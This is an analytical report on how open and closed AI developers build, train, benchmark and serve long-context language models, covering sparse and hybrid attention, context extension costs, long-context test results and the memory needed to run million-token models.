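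To adopt a hybrid, Upstage had to train almost the whole model again. It could reuse only 5.69 billion parameters from its previous model, about 2.3% of the new one. In a test, reusing them reduced the training needed to reach a loss of 1.8 from 21.5 to 12.6 billion tokens. However, the full run covered about 12 trillion tokens, so saving 9 billion shortens it by less than 0.1% unless the saving grows as training continues. Excluding attention, the run required about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which a thousand H100s could perform in about a month at 40% of their rated speed. That total is roughly a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

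Xiaomi went further and developed a sparse design without an indexer. *HySparse* (Gao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds on published findings that neighbouring layers tend to attend to the same tokens and that layers can share a cache with little loss. A full-attention layer finds the important tokens, and the sparse layers after it reuse both its selection and its cache. Only 5 of the 49 layers in their 80-billion-parameter model use full attention, which makes the cache nearly ten times smaller. The model scored 62.2 on MMLU, compared with 61.8 for a version with full attention everywhere.

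The first version of HySparse selected tokens in blocks of 64, which looked harmless in tests after pre-training. But *HySparse2* (Wei, Gao et al., 2026) reports that it did noticeably worse on long tasks with many turns. Selecting individual tokens instead, with the same attention budget, raised the score on the retrieval test RULER-v2 from 49.6 to 56.1. An early adopter can therefore copy a flaw that the original developer has not yet noticed.

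HySparse2 also adopts YOCO's idea of building the upper layers' cache from lower layers, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does. DeepSeek had to approximate the upper layers' sliding-window entries, but Xiaomi avoids this by dropping the separate window and always including the last 128 tokens in the selection. The servers that read prompts then need only the first 25 of the 49 layers.

### What developers release and what they keep

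An open release normally includes the trained weights and code for running them. DeepSeek published its code for V3.2 partly to settle details the report might leave ambiguous. Training a similar model also requires kernels, the low-level programs that carry out attention on a GPU. Moonshot released its kernel for KDA with Kimi Linear. The Solar Open 2 report describes its change to the delta rule as switching on an option that Kimi Linear had left off, which suggests that Upstage could build on shared code. Kuaishou released training scripts and trained models with its *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026).

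Support in serving software matters just as much to a host, and a new cache design can take considerable work to add. DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-V4* that its mixture of cache types breaks the assumptions of PagedAttention, vLLM's method of dividing the cache into uniform blocks. Even so, *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports running V4-Flash through vLLM on two B200 GPUs.

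Adopters who keep the original design can also use software that others have written for it. *XM-Sparse* (2026), a system for keeping caches outside the GPU, works with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.3, which each select 2,048 tokens. The paper compares it with HiSparse, a similar system already part of SGLang, another program for serving models. Z.ai also widened the choice of hardware by adapting GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend.

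Developers usually keep their training data to themselves. The Solar Open 2 report describes how Upstage filtered 20 trillion tokens down to 10 trillion, but another developer can't recover the text from that description. Training data can make a large difference to a model's scores. With equal training budgets, Upstage's new data raised scores by 0.216 on English programming tests and 0.146 on English mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

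Developers also often leave out their reinforcement-learning environments and the programs that check a model's work in them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes generating more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, but DeepSeek did not release them with the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* says that the company introduced no new post-training algorithms and that all the substantive changes were in the data pipeline. If that is right, a developer who copies the published architecture and algorithms still lacks much of what improved the model.

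### Extending the context window

Developers usually extend a window in two steps, first rescaling the position encoding and then training on longer sequences. Rotary encoding groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. For a head dimension d, pair i turns by

θᵢ = base^(−2i/d)

radians per token. The attention score then depends on the distance between two tokens. The fast pairs complete many full turns within a normal window, but the slow ones do not. With a base of 10,000 and a head dimension of 128, the slowest pair needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. A model trained on 8,192 tokens has only seen that pair turn through about 54 degrees. At 32,768 tokens it turns through about 217 degrees, so the model meets angles it has never learned to interpret.

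Raising the base slows the rotation. With a base of 640,000, the slowest pair takes about 3.3 million tokens to complete a full turn and rotates less than four degrees over 32,768 tokens. Gao and colleagues used this base to extend a seven-billion-parameter model from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens. The model still needs training afterwards, because the slower pairs now represent distance on a new scale and because it has not learned to use distant text.

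The next table shows how many tokens developers used in the training stages that extended context length. Several of these stages also taught the model other things, such as reasoning or working as an agent, so the figures are upper limits on the tokens used for the extension itself. The figure for GLM-5 is its total of 28.5 trillion tokens minus the 27 trillion in the first stage.

| Model | Parameters | Window extended | Tokens | Share of pre-training |
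|---|---|---|---|---|
| HySparse | 7 billion | 8,000 to 32,000 | 200 billion | 17% |
| HySparse2 | 80 billion | 32,000 to 256,000 | 100 billion | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 8,000 to 128,000 | 800 billion | 5% |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 4,000 to 200,000 | about 1.5 trillion | 5% |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | up to 1 million | 900 billion | 8% |

The number of training tokens doesn't rise steadily with the length of the context window, so developers seem to choose that number partly to suit their other training goals. HySparse2 and Solar Open 2 need no rescaling because the layers that can access distant text use no position encoding. Upstage argues that such a model can in principle handle inputs of any length, but it still trained Solar Open 2 on 900 billion tokens to reach a context window of one million tokens.

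Excluding attention, that stage took about 57,000 H100-hours at 40% of rated speed. If every sequence had been a million tokens long, attention in the 12 full-attention layers would have raised the total to about 450,000 hours. At $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek uses for the comparable H800, the stage cost between about $110,000 and $900,000, which a company that can afford to pre-train a model of this size can also afford.

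### Adding efficient attention to a finished model

Developers have added sparse attention at increasingly early stages of training. DeepSeek added it to V3.2 through continued training, introduced it in V4-Flash after a trillion tokens, and trained V4.1-Flash with it from scratch at a sequence length of 64,000. Adding it early lets the whole model adapt to attending to only some of the earlier tokens and reduces the compute needed for the rest of training, but a developer can keep its existing model if it adds sparse attention afterward.

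DeepSeek built V3.2 from a model with a 128,000-token window. It first froze that model and trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens, then trained both together on 943.7 billion tokens. Z.ai followed the same procedure with GLM-5 but used only 20 billion tokens in the second stage, 47 times fewer. The calculation used for Solar Open 2, which leaves out attention, puts the second stage at about 3,400 H100-hours (about $7,000) for GLM-5 and 147,000 (about $290,000) for V3.2. Including attention might roughly double the figures for both models.

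The shorter training seems to have been enough. At 128,000 tokens, GLM-5's base model scored 6.3 points higher after the change on a long version of SQuAD, a question-answering test. It scored 3.3 points lower on a long version of HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. Scores on two retrieval tests changed little. The main attention still skips the tokens that the indexer doesn't select, so Z.ai's description of the method as "lossless by construction" is too strong.

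Z.ai also compared several retrofits on smaller models. GLM-9B used grouped-query attention in all 40 layers. Z.ai replaced it in half of them, then trained the model on 190 billion tokens. Z.ai applied sparse attention to every layer of GLM-4.7-Flash. The table shows the results on RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tests, with 128,000-token inputs.

| Model | New attention | Further training | RULER before | RULER after |
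|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-9B | Sliding window in alternate layers | None | 75.3 | 6.5 |
| GLM-9B | Sliding window in alternate layers | 190 billion tokens | 75.3 | 44.9 |
| GLM-9B | Sliding window in layers chosen by a search | 190 billion tokens | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| GLM-9B | Simplified linear attention in half the layers | 190 billion tokens | 75.3 | 67.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Sparse attention | Indexer only, 1,000 steps | 79.2 | 71.4 |
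| GLM-4.7-Flash | Sparse attention | Indexer, then 150 billion tokens with the whole model | 79.2 | 78.9 |

The sparse model keeps all its cache entries and can look up any of them, which probably explains its much smaller loss. The models differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that an existing full-attention model is easier to convert to sparse attention than to linear attention, even though linear hybrids trained that way from the start do well.

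Kuaishou's retrofit shows that small developers can combine parts from several designs. Its models, with 1.9 and 4 billion parameters, already stored summaries of distant text in most layers. Kuaishou merged these summaries further using learned weights, as in DeepSeek-V4, and replaced full attention with a version of DeepSeek's indexer that selects blocks of text. At 128,000 tokens, the smaller model's cache shrank by 40% and prefill became 1.5 times as fast. Retrieval held up well, but performance fell on tasks that require information from across the text, such as finding the most frequent words. The larger model needed an extra normalisation step to adapt well.

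Conversion can take far less training. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes converting two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B to sparse attention on Nvidia H20 GPUs. The researchers put the same short passage at the beginning and end of a long text and measured which attention heads connected the two copies. These retrieval heads, 15% of the total, could still attend to the whole text, while the others could attend only to the first few tokens and a window of 8,192 tokens. They then trained a small indexer for the retrieval heads and trained the sparse model for about 600 steps to match the original's predictions. At one sequence of average length per step, that is about 29 million tokens.

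They claim near-lossless accuracy on long documents and reasoning tests, with prefill 9.4 times as fast at a million tokens but decode only about twice as fast. Their indexer selects enough tokens to cover 90% of the attention weight, which in one test took 8,504 of 35,483 tokens. The top 2,048, the fixed number DeepSeek uses, covered only 64%. This may help explain why DeepSeek's design needs more training, since the model has to learn to concentrate its attention on fewer tokens.

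Even a small change to a very large model needs many GPUs. *SparDA* (2026) adapted the 754-billion-parameter GLM-5.1 by training only a small added component, which predicts the tokens that the next layer will select. The rest of the model stayed frozen but still had to be spread over at least 32 GPUs.

*Learning how to Forget* (Seeger, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the hardware needed to train smaller models on long inputs to a single Nvidia A100 with 40 GB of memory. Training on long inputs normally takes much more memory than running a model on them, because the computer must keep intermediate results from every part of the text to work out how each parameter contributed to the error. The paper's method divides the text into segments and processes one layer and one segment at a time. It stores what it needs in ordinary computer memory, recalculates the rest, and records only the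 cache entries that changed. GPU memory use stays constant as the text gets longer, though the calculation takes more time.

Seeger and colleagues' method suits fixed-size caches, which discard the entries that seem least useful. Models fine-tuned with such a cache often did better than models fine-tuned with full attention and given the cache only afterwards. Seeger and colleagues also object that developers must use DeepSeek's sparse attention from pre-training onwards, which adds to the cost. GLM-5 suggests that the added cost can be small, but converting a model to sparse attention still requires enough hardware to train the whole model.

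### Training on very long attempts

Reinforcement learning on long attempts is still slow even with efficient attention. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, generating a million tokens for one attempt takes more than five hours. Software agents generate a smaller share of the text in each attempt, but the training system also has to wait for their tools to run.

Each long attempt also provides little feedback. The method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* generates a group of attempts at the same task and gives each attempt an advantage equal to its score minus the group's average. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a million-token attempt may yield only one number as feedback. If all attempts in the group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from their scores. DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of its pre-training budget.

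*DeepSeek-V4* describes the systems that DeepSeek built for attempts of up to a million tokens. Because machines fail and more urgent jobs can interrupt a run, the system saves each token as soon as the model generates it. When a run resumes after an interruption, the system restores the saved cache, or rebuilds it from the recorded tokens if a machine has failed.

Simply restarting interrupted attempts would bias the training. If each hour carries a 10% risk of interruption, a one-hour attempt has a 90% chance of finishing, but a ten-hour attempt has only a 35% chance. Short attempts would be overrepresented among those that finish, and the model would learn to write shorter answers.

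Agents also need a place to run their programs. DeepSeek uses sandboxes, isolated environments that range from simple function calls to complete virtual machines, and a single cluster manages hundreds of thousands of them at once. The system records every command and its result. When a job resumes, the system replays the stored results instead of running the commands again, since repeating a command such as a payment or a deletion could change the outcome.

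The attempts are also awkward to feed into training. DeepSeek separates the short description of each attempt from its much larger token data, so it can shuffle and schedule attempts using the descriptions alone and load the tokens only when needed. V4's merged cache entries are another difficulty, because a block of tokens may be split between two GPUs, which then have to exchange part of it.

Another developer can save design work by reading about these systems, but it still has to build and run them. Adopting sparse attention can take a few thousand GPU-hours, while long reinforcement learning requires a large cluster, reliable software and many well-checked tasks. Efficient attention makes this training cheaper, but developers that already have the cluster, software and tasks still have an advantage.

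### Who can learn from whom

Open publication also helps closed laboratories. They can read DeepSeek's papers, inspect the released models and adopt whatever works, while followers can't read the closed laboratories' internal papers. Through an API, outsiders can see a closed model's answers, speed and price, but not how its attention works. They therefore can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic already uses a method similar to or better than DeepSeek's sparse attention.

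Some large companies use published ideas about attention. Gao and colleagues list Apple's foundation model and Google's Gemma 3n among models whose layers share a cache, a method that YOCO helped introduce.

Open developers also learn some methods from closed laboratories. Xiaomi's researchers took their treatment of attention sinks from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family, and DeepSeek cites OpenAI for a technique that stabilised the training of V4. But closed laboratories can choose which methods to reveal, and have little reason to share those that give them an advantage.

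A published method can make followers more efficient than a closed laboratory only if the laboratory has nothing as good, and only until the laboratory adopts the method too. Z.ai took about five months to adopt sparse attention in a new flagship model. A laboratory with more researchers and computers could probably do it at least as quickly.

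## How well do open and closed models use long contexts?

Methods for handling longer contexts spread between developers within months, but a model that accepts a long input may not use it well. Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025, accepts ten million tokens, yet by one estimate its accuracy falls below 80% before its input reaches 500 tokens. A developer's lag in advertised context length can therefore differ greatly from its lag in usable context length.

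### Long context as a capability

A long context window lets a model read long documents. It can also hold a whole codebase, so the model can check how a change in one file affects the others. Reasoning models need space for their intermediate steps, and software agents need it for their own history, which they have to discard or summarise if the window is small. A model can also learn from examples in its input. After reading a few hundred customer complaints that a company has categorised, it can sort new ones the same way without any change to its parameters.

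In an essay that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example, Epoch AI argues that much longer contexts could provide a form of continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after release. The model would keep a record of its work in context and learn from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI estimates that an agent working on a computer uses 500 tokens a second, based on two screenshots per second at 250 tokens each. At that rate, a million tokens hold about half an hour of work, ten million hold around six hours, and ten billion hold eight months.

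Text takes much less space. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day at work and thinks at the speed of speech for six hours, which adds another 60,000. It rounds the total up to 100,000 a day, or about 36 million a year. By that estimate, a million-token window already holds ten days of work.

The essay also argues that long contexts support more reinforcement learning by allowing longer attempts and by letting a model reason at length when it checks another model's work or builds new training tasks.

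Epoch AI adds several caveats. Some practical knowledge may be lost when it is written down, and a company would have to record its work in a form the model can read. Attempts that last weeks would slow research, because developers would have to wait that long to see whether a new method works. Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window because it was too expensive to run. Models also lose coherence well before their windows are full. On Vending Bench, a test in which a model runs a small vending-machine business, models sometimes go off course and lose large sums.

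The essay gives good reasons to want longer usable contexts, but it is mostly about what they would make possible. Tests are needed to determine whether current models can learn from long experience in this way.

### What long-context tests measure

In the simplest tests, a model must find one fact (the needle) in a long, mostly unrelated text (the haystack). In an example from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the needle is that the writer's best tip from a college classmate was to write every week, and the question is what the best writing advice from that classmate was. The question and needle share most of their words, so a model can succeed largely by matching words. NoLiMa, a harder variant, avoids this overlap. One of its needles is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

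Other tests hide several similar items. In MRCR, as *TrajLong* (2026) describes it, the model must find and reproduce one particular response in a long conversation full of similar requests. For example, if the user has asked for eight poems about the sea, the model might have to repeat the fifth. All eight poems match the topic, so the model must also keep track of their order. MRCR has versions with two, four or eight needles.

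A third group of tests requires the model to use most or all of the input. In the synthetic part of Oolong, the model must interpret many separate records and then count or compare them, so one missed record can make the answer wrong. In GraphWalks, the model gets a list of the connections in a network and must work out, for example, which points are reachable from a given starting point. Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks input also means a larger network, so a falling score may reflect a harder puzzle as well as a longer text.

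### Growth in windows and in usable context

Epoch AI has measured the growth of both. For context windows, it started with 123 models and kept those whose window was among the ten longest at release. Their windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 10-fold to 50-fold. The early data probably inflate this figure, because the list contained so few models in 2023 that even Llama 2, with a 4,000-token window, counted among the ten longest. The longest window on the list grew from 100,000 tokens in July 2023 to ten million in April 2025, or about 14-fold a year.

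To measure usable context, Epoch AI estimated the input length at which each model's accuracy falls to 80%. It used Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well models understand stories, and the two-needle version of MRCR. For each test, it fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and found where the line crossed 80%. It then averaged the lengths from the two tests. For example, if a model scores 95% at 8,000 tokens and 85% at 32,000 on one test, it loses five points with each doubling, so the line crosses 80% at 64,000.

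By this measure, usable context grew more than 250-fold in the nine months to June 2025. This figure seems to be based on the fitted trend of about 3,000-fold a year, which has a confidence interval of 200-fold to 20,000-fold. The best individual result rose 128-fold over the same period, from about 6,900 tokens to 877,000. The table shows selected models.

| Model | Weights | Release | Window | Length at 80% accuracy |
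|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, second version | Closed | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,900 |
| o1 | Closed | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | January 2025 | 130,000 | 4,900 |
| QwQ-32B | Open | March 2025 | 130,000 | 14,300 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | April 2025 | 10 million | 460 |
| o3 | Closed | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | Open | May 2025 | 130,000 | 9,600 |
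| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | Closed | June 2025 | 1 million | 877,000 |

These lengths are rough, because a small change in accuracy can change them a lot. If a model loses one point of accuracy each time the context doubles, four extra points make its usable context 16 times as long. Epoch AI lists the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 25 March 2025 twice, once with 122,505 tokens and once with 13,643. Only 30 models had results on both tests. For the others, Epoch AI estimated the missing result from a fairly weak correlation between the two. Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens, so the 877,000 for the June version is partly an extrapolation.

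The result depends even more on the test. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a usable context of most of its window when the conversation contained two similar items, or "needles". With eight, it scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of the window.

The published data still end in June 2025, and context windows have probably not kept growing 30-fold a year since then. At that rate, a window of a million tokens in mid-2025 would have reached 30 million by mid-2026, but the leading open models of 2026 accept about a million. Closed models do not seem to accept much more. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the newest closed models only up to 512,000 tokens, so that their reasoning would still fit in the window.

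### What length does to performance

In July 2025, Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, tried to isolate the effect of input length by keeping the question and the needle the same and changing only the amount of surrounding text. It tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, at eight input lengths and with the needle in 11 positions.

Performance fell as inputs got longer. It fell faster when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question, even though the better models could match the same pairs in short inputs. The position of the needle made no notable difference. Adding a distractor, such as a college professor's tip when the question asked for a classmate's, lowered scores, and four distractors lowered them further. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences than when it left the essays intact.

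In a more realistic test, the models answered questions about past conversations after reading either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All of them did much better with the short version. Reasoning before answering improved results with both versions, but the short one still gave better results. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that short, well-chosen inputs work better, but it published its code, so others can repeat the experiment.

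Newer models have largely overcome the simplest of these problems. Yen and colleagues, from Princeton University and the trading firm Jane Street, tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The closed models scored near the maximum on recall tests at 512,000 tokens, and the better open-weight models scored above 90% at 128,000. The researchers then tested two abilities using tasks whose answers do not appear anywhere in the text.

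The first is state tracking, in which the model follows a long series of changes. In one task, balls lie under cups, the text describes one swap after another, and the model must say where the balls end up. Each step is easy, and a person with enough time could solve every task perfectly, but a single mistake can make the final answer wrong. If a model follows each swap correctly 99.9% of the time, it has a 90% chance of following 100 swaps without error and less than a 1% chance of following 5,000. On this task and two similar ones, the closed models often did no better than naive strategies such as guessing.

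The second is pattern learning, in which the model infers a rule or habit from many observations. For example, it reads a chess player's past games and predicts the player's next move in a new position. A longer input should help, since it contains more evidence. Scores sometimes rose at moderate lengths but declined at long ones. This is a problem for the idea that models could learn on the job from an ever longer record of their work, because current models seem to learn less from very long inputs.

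Open-weight models had the same weaknesses at 128,000 tokens. Performance on these tasks fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Yen and colleagues tested open models at shorter lengths than closed ones and did not test DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi K3, so their results are weak evidence about the gap between the best open and closed models.

The conditions were also stricter than in normal use. The models had about 16,000 tokens for reasoning, which some used up before reaching an answer, and were told not to solve the state-tracking tasks with code. An agent allowed to write code could easily track the cups, but a program that learns a manager's preferences from months of emails would be harder to write.

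### Scores at 128,000 and one million tokens

DeepSeek says V4-Pro surpasses "even Gemini-3.1-Pro on academic benchmarks" with a million tokens of context. The claim is based on two tests, MRCR and CorpusQA, which DeepSeek considers closer to real use. DeepSeek ran both tests itself, on its own model and its competitors' models.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an outside comparison, tested 26 open and closed models on eight kinds of task. It averages scores over input lengths from 8,000 to either 128,000 or a million tokens. Each part of the range is weighted by its width, so inputs above 128,000 tokens make up nearly 90% of the second average.

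The table's third and fourth columns come from Huang and colleagues, who used the eight-needle version of MRCR and counted only exact answers. The last two columns are DeepSeek's own figures.

| Model | Weights | MRCR, 8,000 to 128,000 | MRCR, 8,000 to 1 million | MRCR, 1 million (DeepSeek) | CorpusQA, 1 million (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | – | – | 92.9 | 71.7 |
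| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 85.0 | 49.7 | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 88.2 | 47.3 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | – | – | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Open | – | – | 78.7 | 60.5 |

On DeepSeek's tests, V4-Pro leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by seven or eight points but, as *DeepSeek-V4* acknowledges, trails Opus 4.6 by nine or ten. Even the much smaller V4-Flash scores above Gemini. The comparison leaves out some important competitors: GPT-5.4, because OpenAI's service failed to answer many of the requests, and the open models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1.

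The account on Hugging Face puts V4-Pro's accuracy at only 0.59 at one million tokens, so the model's 83.5 is also probably not its score at exactly that length. The 83.5 may be an average over all lengths up to a million, in which case the other models' scores in the same column are averages too.

The independent results support only part of DeepSeek's claim. Huang and colleagues find that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro comes closer to the leading closed models than two other large open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.6, do. But Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first among all 26 models in their overall ranking up to 128,000 tokens, so V4-Pro's advantage over Gemini does not extend to a wider range of tasks, at least at that length. Opus 4.6 leads the ranking up to a million tokens, as it does on DeepSeek's tests, and GPT-5.5 is third in both.

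Closed models also score much lower at long lengths. Judging from each model's two averages, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact answer only about 45% of the time between 128,000 and a million tokens, and GPT-5.2 about 42%. Overall scores fell by an average of 24% when Huang and colleagues raised the maximum length from 128,000 tokens to a million. Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, while the open model GLM-4.7, without reasoning, lost 60.5%. Some of the steepest losses may have occurred because the testers cut the middle out of any input that exceeded a model's window, which could have removed the answer.

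A good score on one kind of task is also a poor predictor of scores on others. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both kept averages of about 98% on learning from examples up to a million tokens, but lost nearly half of their retrieval scores. The examples in such tests mostly teach a model how to assign labels, which seems much easier than learning how a particular person plays chess. At 128,000 tokens, the models' rankings on code were almost unrelated to their rankings on retrieval, with a correlation of 0.07, so MRCR is very little help to a developer choosing a model to work on a large codebase.

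How well a model uses a long context also depends on how much it reasons. On DeepSeek's MRCR test, V4-Pro scores 44.7 without reasoning and 83.3 at the high reasoning setting. The maximum setting adds only 0.2 points. On CorpusQA, V4-Flash scores 15.5 without reasoning and 59.3 at the high setting. A user who turns reasoning off to save money therefore loses much of the model's ability to use a long input.

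V4.1-Flash uses even more efficient attention, but its effect on the use of long inputs is less clear. Before post-training, the model scored 45.2 on LongBench v2, about the same as V4-Flash (44.7) but well below V4-Pro (51.5). On MMLU-Pro, which has short inputs, it scored slightly above V4-Pro. Its weaker result on long inputs could be due to its smaller size as easily as to its attention design. The finished model did well in DeepSeek's tests as a coding agent with a million-token window, but those scores don't show how much of the window it used. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports no test of the finished model's retrieval from long inputs. DeepSeek says it found no systematic loss of capability, but warns that the model may still select the wrong text in untested situations.

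### The lag in long contexts

The next table compares when closed and open-weight models reached several milestones. The first three rows use Epoch AI's list of models, which is not exhaustive, so a model missing from the list could have reached a milestone earlier.

| Milestone | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 100,000 tokens | Claude 2, July 2023 | Phi-3-medium, April 2024 | 9 months |
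| Window of 1 million tokens | Gemini 1.5 Flash, May 2024 | Llama 4, April 2025 | 10 months |
| 80% accuracy at 14,000 tokens | o1, December 2024 | QwQ-32B, March 2025 | 3 months |
| 80% accuracy at 100,000 tokens | Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3, March to April 2025 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026, or an earlier model | at most 12 to 13 months |
| Score of 80 on DeepSeek's MRCR test at 1 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026, or an earlier model | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 2 to 3 months or more |

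Open models took nine or ten months to match the closed models' context windows. The lag for million-token windows was more than a year, counting from early 2024, when Google first introduced one, according to Chroma. Open models have since caught up in window size, partly because the leaders' windows have grown so little. Even if the leaders chose to stop expanding them, followers can catch up just as they would if the leaders had hit a performance ceiling.

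In early 2025, open models were only about three months behind closed ones in usable context at 14,000 tokens. Closed models then improved very quickly, and by June 2025 the best one in Epoch AI's data had a usable context about 60 times as long as that of the best open model. The lag of 12 to 13 months in the fourth row is an upper limit, because the tests differ and another open model may have reached 80% before V4-Pro. An earlier open model is more likely because some scored above 90% on recall at 128,000 tokens in Yen and colleagues' tests.

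The lag at a million tokens is the hardest to estimate. If the extrapolated figure of 877,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro is right, closed models came close to using a million tokens well in June 2025, and V4-Pro followed more than ten months later. Measured from Opus 4.6 instead, the lag is two to three months, compared with an average of four months on the general ECI. But this shorter lag measures only the time to reach a score of 80. Opus 4.6 scored 92.9 in February 2026, and V4-Pro did not reach that level.

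## Who can afford to run and use a million-token model?

Anyone may download DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, which both accept a million tokens. V4-Flash runs on two GPUs, while K3 needs at least eight of the largest GPUs. Most people will therefore use such models through a provider that charges by the token. The price depends on how many long requests the provider can fit in memory, what the licence allows and how much computing capacity is available.

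### Memory for the cache

*HiSparse* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a single request of 128,000 tokens to GLM-5.1 took 13.09 GB of cache. It calculates that a million tokens would take over 100 GB, most of the 141 GB on an Nvidia H200. But each GPU in an eight-GPU server also has to hold about 94 GB of the model's weights, at one byte per parameter. After other overheads, about 30 GB per GPU remains for caches. The server can then handle about 15 requests of 128,000 tokens at once, but not one of a million.

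GLM-5.1 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, so each layer reads only 2,048 entries for each new token, or about 200 MB across all layers. The server still has to store all 13 GB, because the selection keeps changing. When Xie and colleagues recorded the selections for a 100,000-token prompt, on average 30% of the entries selected at each step had not been selected at the step before.

HiSparse moves the full cache to the server's ordinary memory. The GPU keeps only 4,096 entries per layer for each request, twice the 2,048 that the model selects at each step. HiSparse fetches any selected entries that aren't already on the GPU and discards the GPU entries that have gone unused the longest. The model's selections and answers stay the same. For a 128,000-token request to GLM-5.1, the cache on the GPU shrinks from 13.09 GB to about 0.4 GB.

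Keeping 4,096 entries on the GPU reduces fetching because successive selections overlap. Fetching every selected entry would take about 7 GB per second for each request, and about a dozen requests would saturate the link between the GPU and ordinary memory. With those entries on the GPU, only 13% of selections require a fetch, so the same link could serve about 70 requests.

The table shows the highest rate at which each system generated text. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses full attention, so the researchers added Quest, a method that selects parts of the cache without further training.

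| Model and hardware | Input tokens | Cache on GPU | HiSparse | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, eight H200s | 4,000 | 2,288 tokens/s | 2,280 tokens/s | 1.0× |
| GLM-5.1, eight H200s | 32,000 | 624 tokens/s | 1,919 tokens/s | 3.1× |
| GLM-5.1, eight H200s | 160,000 | 232 tokens/s | 680 tokens/s | 2.9× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GH200 | 4,000 | 2,430 tokens/s | 2,668 tokens/s | 1.1× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GH200 | 32,000 | 511 tokens/s | 1,824 tokens/s | 3.6× |
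| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GH200 | 200,000 | 111 tokens/s | 520 tokens/s | 4.7× |

The gain comes entirely from serving more requests at once. Individual users wait seven or eight milliseconds longer for each token at low load. With GLM-5.2, the extra wait is about three milliseconds, because groups of its layers share a selection and the system can fetch entries before the later layers need them. Users may still get their answers sooner, because they spend less time in the queue. With 64 simultaneous requests to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average wait for the first token fell from nearly 14 minutes to under three.

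Xie and colleagues did not test inputs longer than 200,000 tokens, so the case for using the method at a million tokens rests on the calculation. The method also requires a lot of ordinary memory. The H200 server had 2 TB, enough for the caches of about 19 GLM-5.1 requests of a million tokens each. Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 machines have only about 480 GB for each CPU, which is comparable to the memory of the GPUs attached to it, so the method helps less there. A provider can also avoid much of the problem by choosing a model with a smaller cache, such as V4-Flash.

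### Memory for the weights

K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 TB at four bits each, but Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, measured the files at 1.561 TB. The 4-bit format also stores scaling factors, which add about 6%, and parts of the model stored at higher precision probably account for the rest of the difference.

According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the smallest suitable machine for running Kimi K3 is a server with eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs. The eight B300s have about 2.3 TB of memory in total, and the model "can barely fit". With the older B200, a provider needs 16 GPUs. Moonshot's Kimi team recommends at least 64 processors with fast connections between them, because the model runs more efficiently when its experts are spread over many GPUs.

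A group of GPUs that can hold a model's weights may still lack room for a long input. A Hugging Face user ran K3 on 16 H200s and had space for only 308,608 tokens of cache across all requests, less than a third of one full window. The reported 7.95 GB per GPU matches the full size of K3's cache entries for that many tokens, so each GPU seems to have held a complete copy. In this setup, adding GPUs frees space on each one by spreading out the weights, but it does not divide the cache. The user stored the cache in 16 bits and left some memory free, so a full window might fit with 8-bit storage and less memory left free.

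The eight-GPU AMD server has more free memory. Each GPU has 288 GiB, of which AMD estimates that the weights take 191 GiB and a million-token context takes 14.4 GiB. The remaining 83 GiB could hold five more such contexts, but the estimate leaves out working memory and other overheads, so the real number would be lower.

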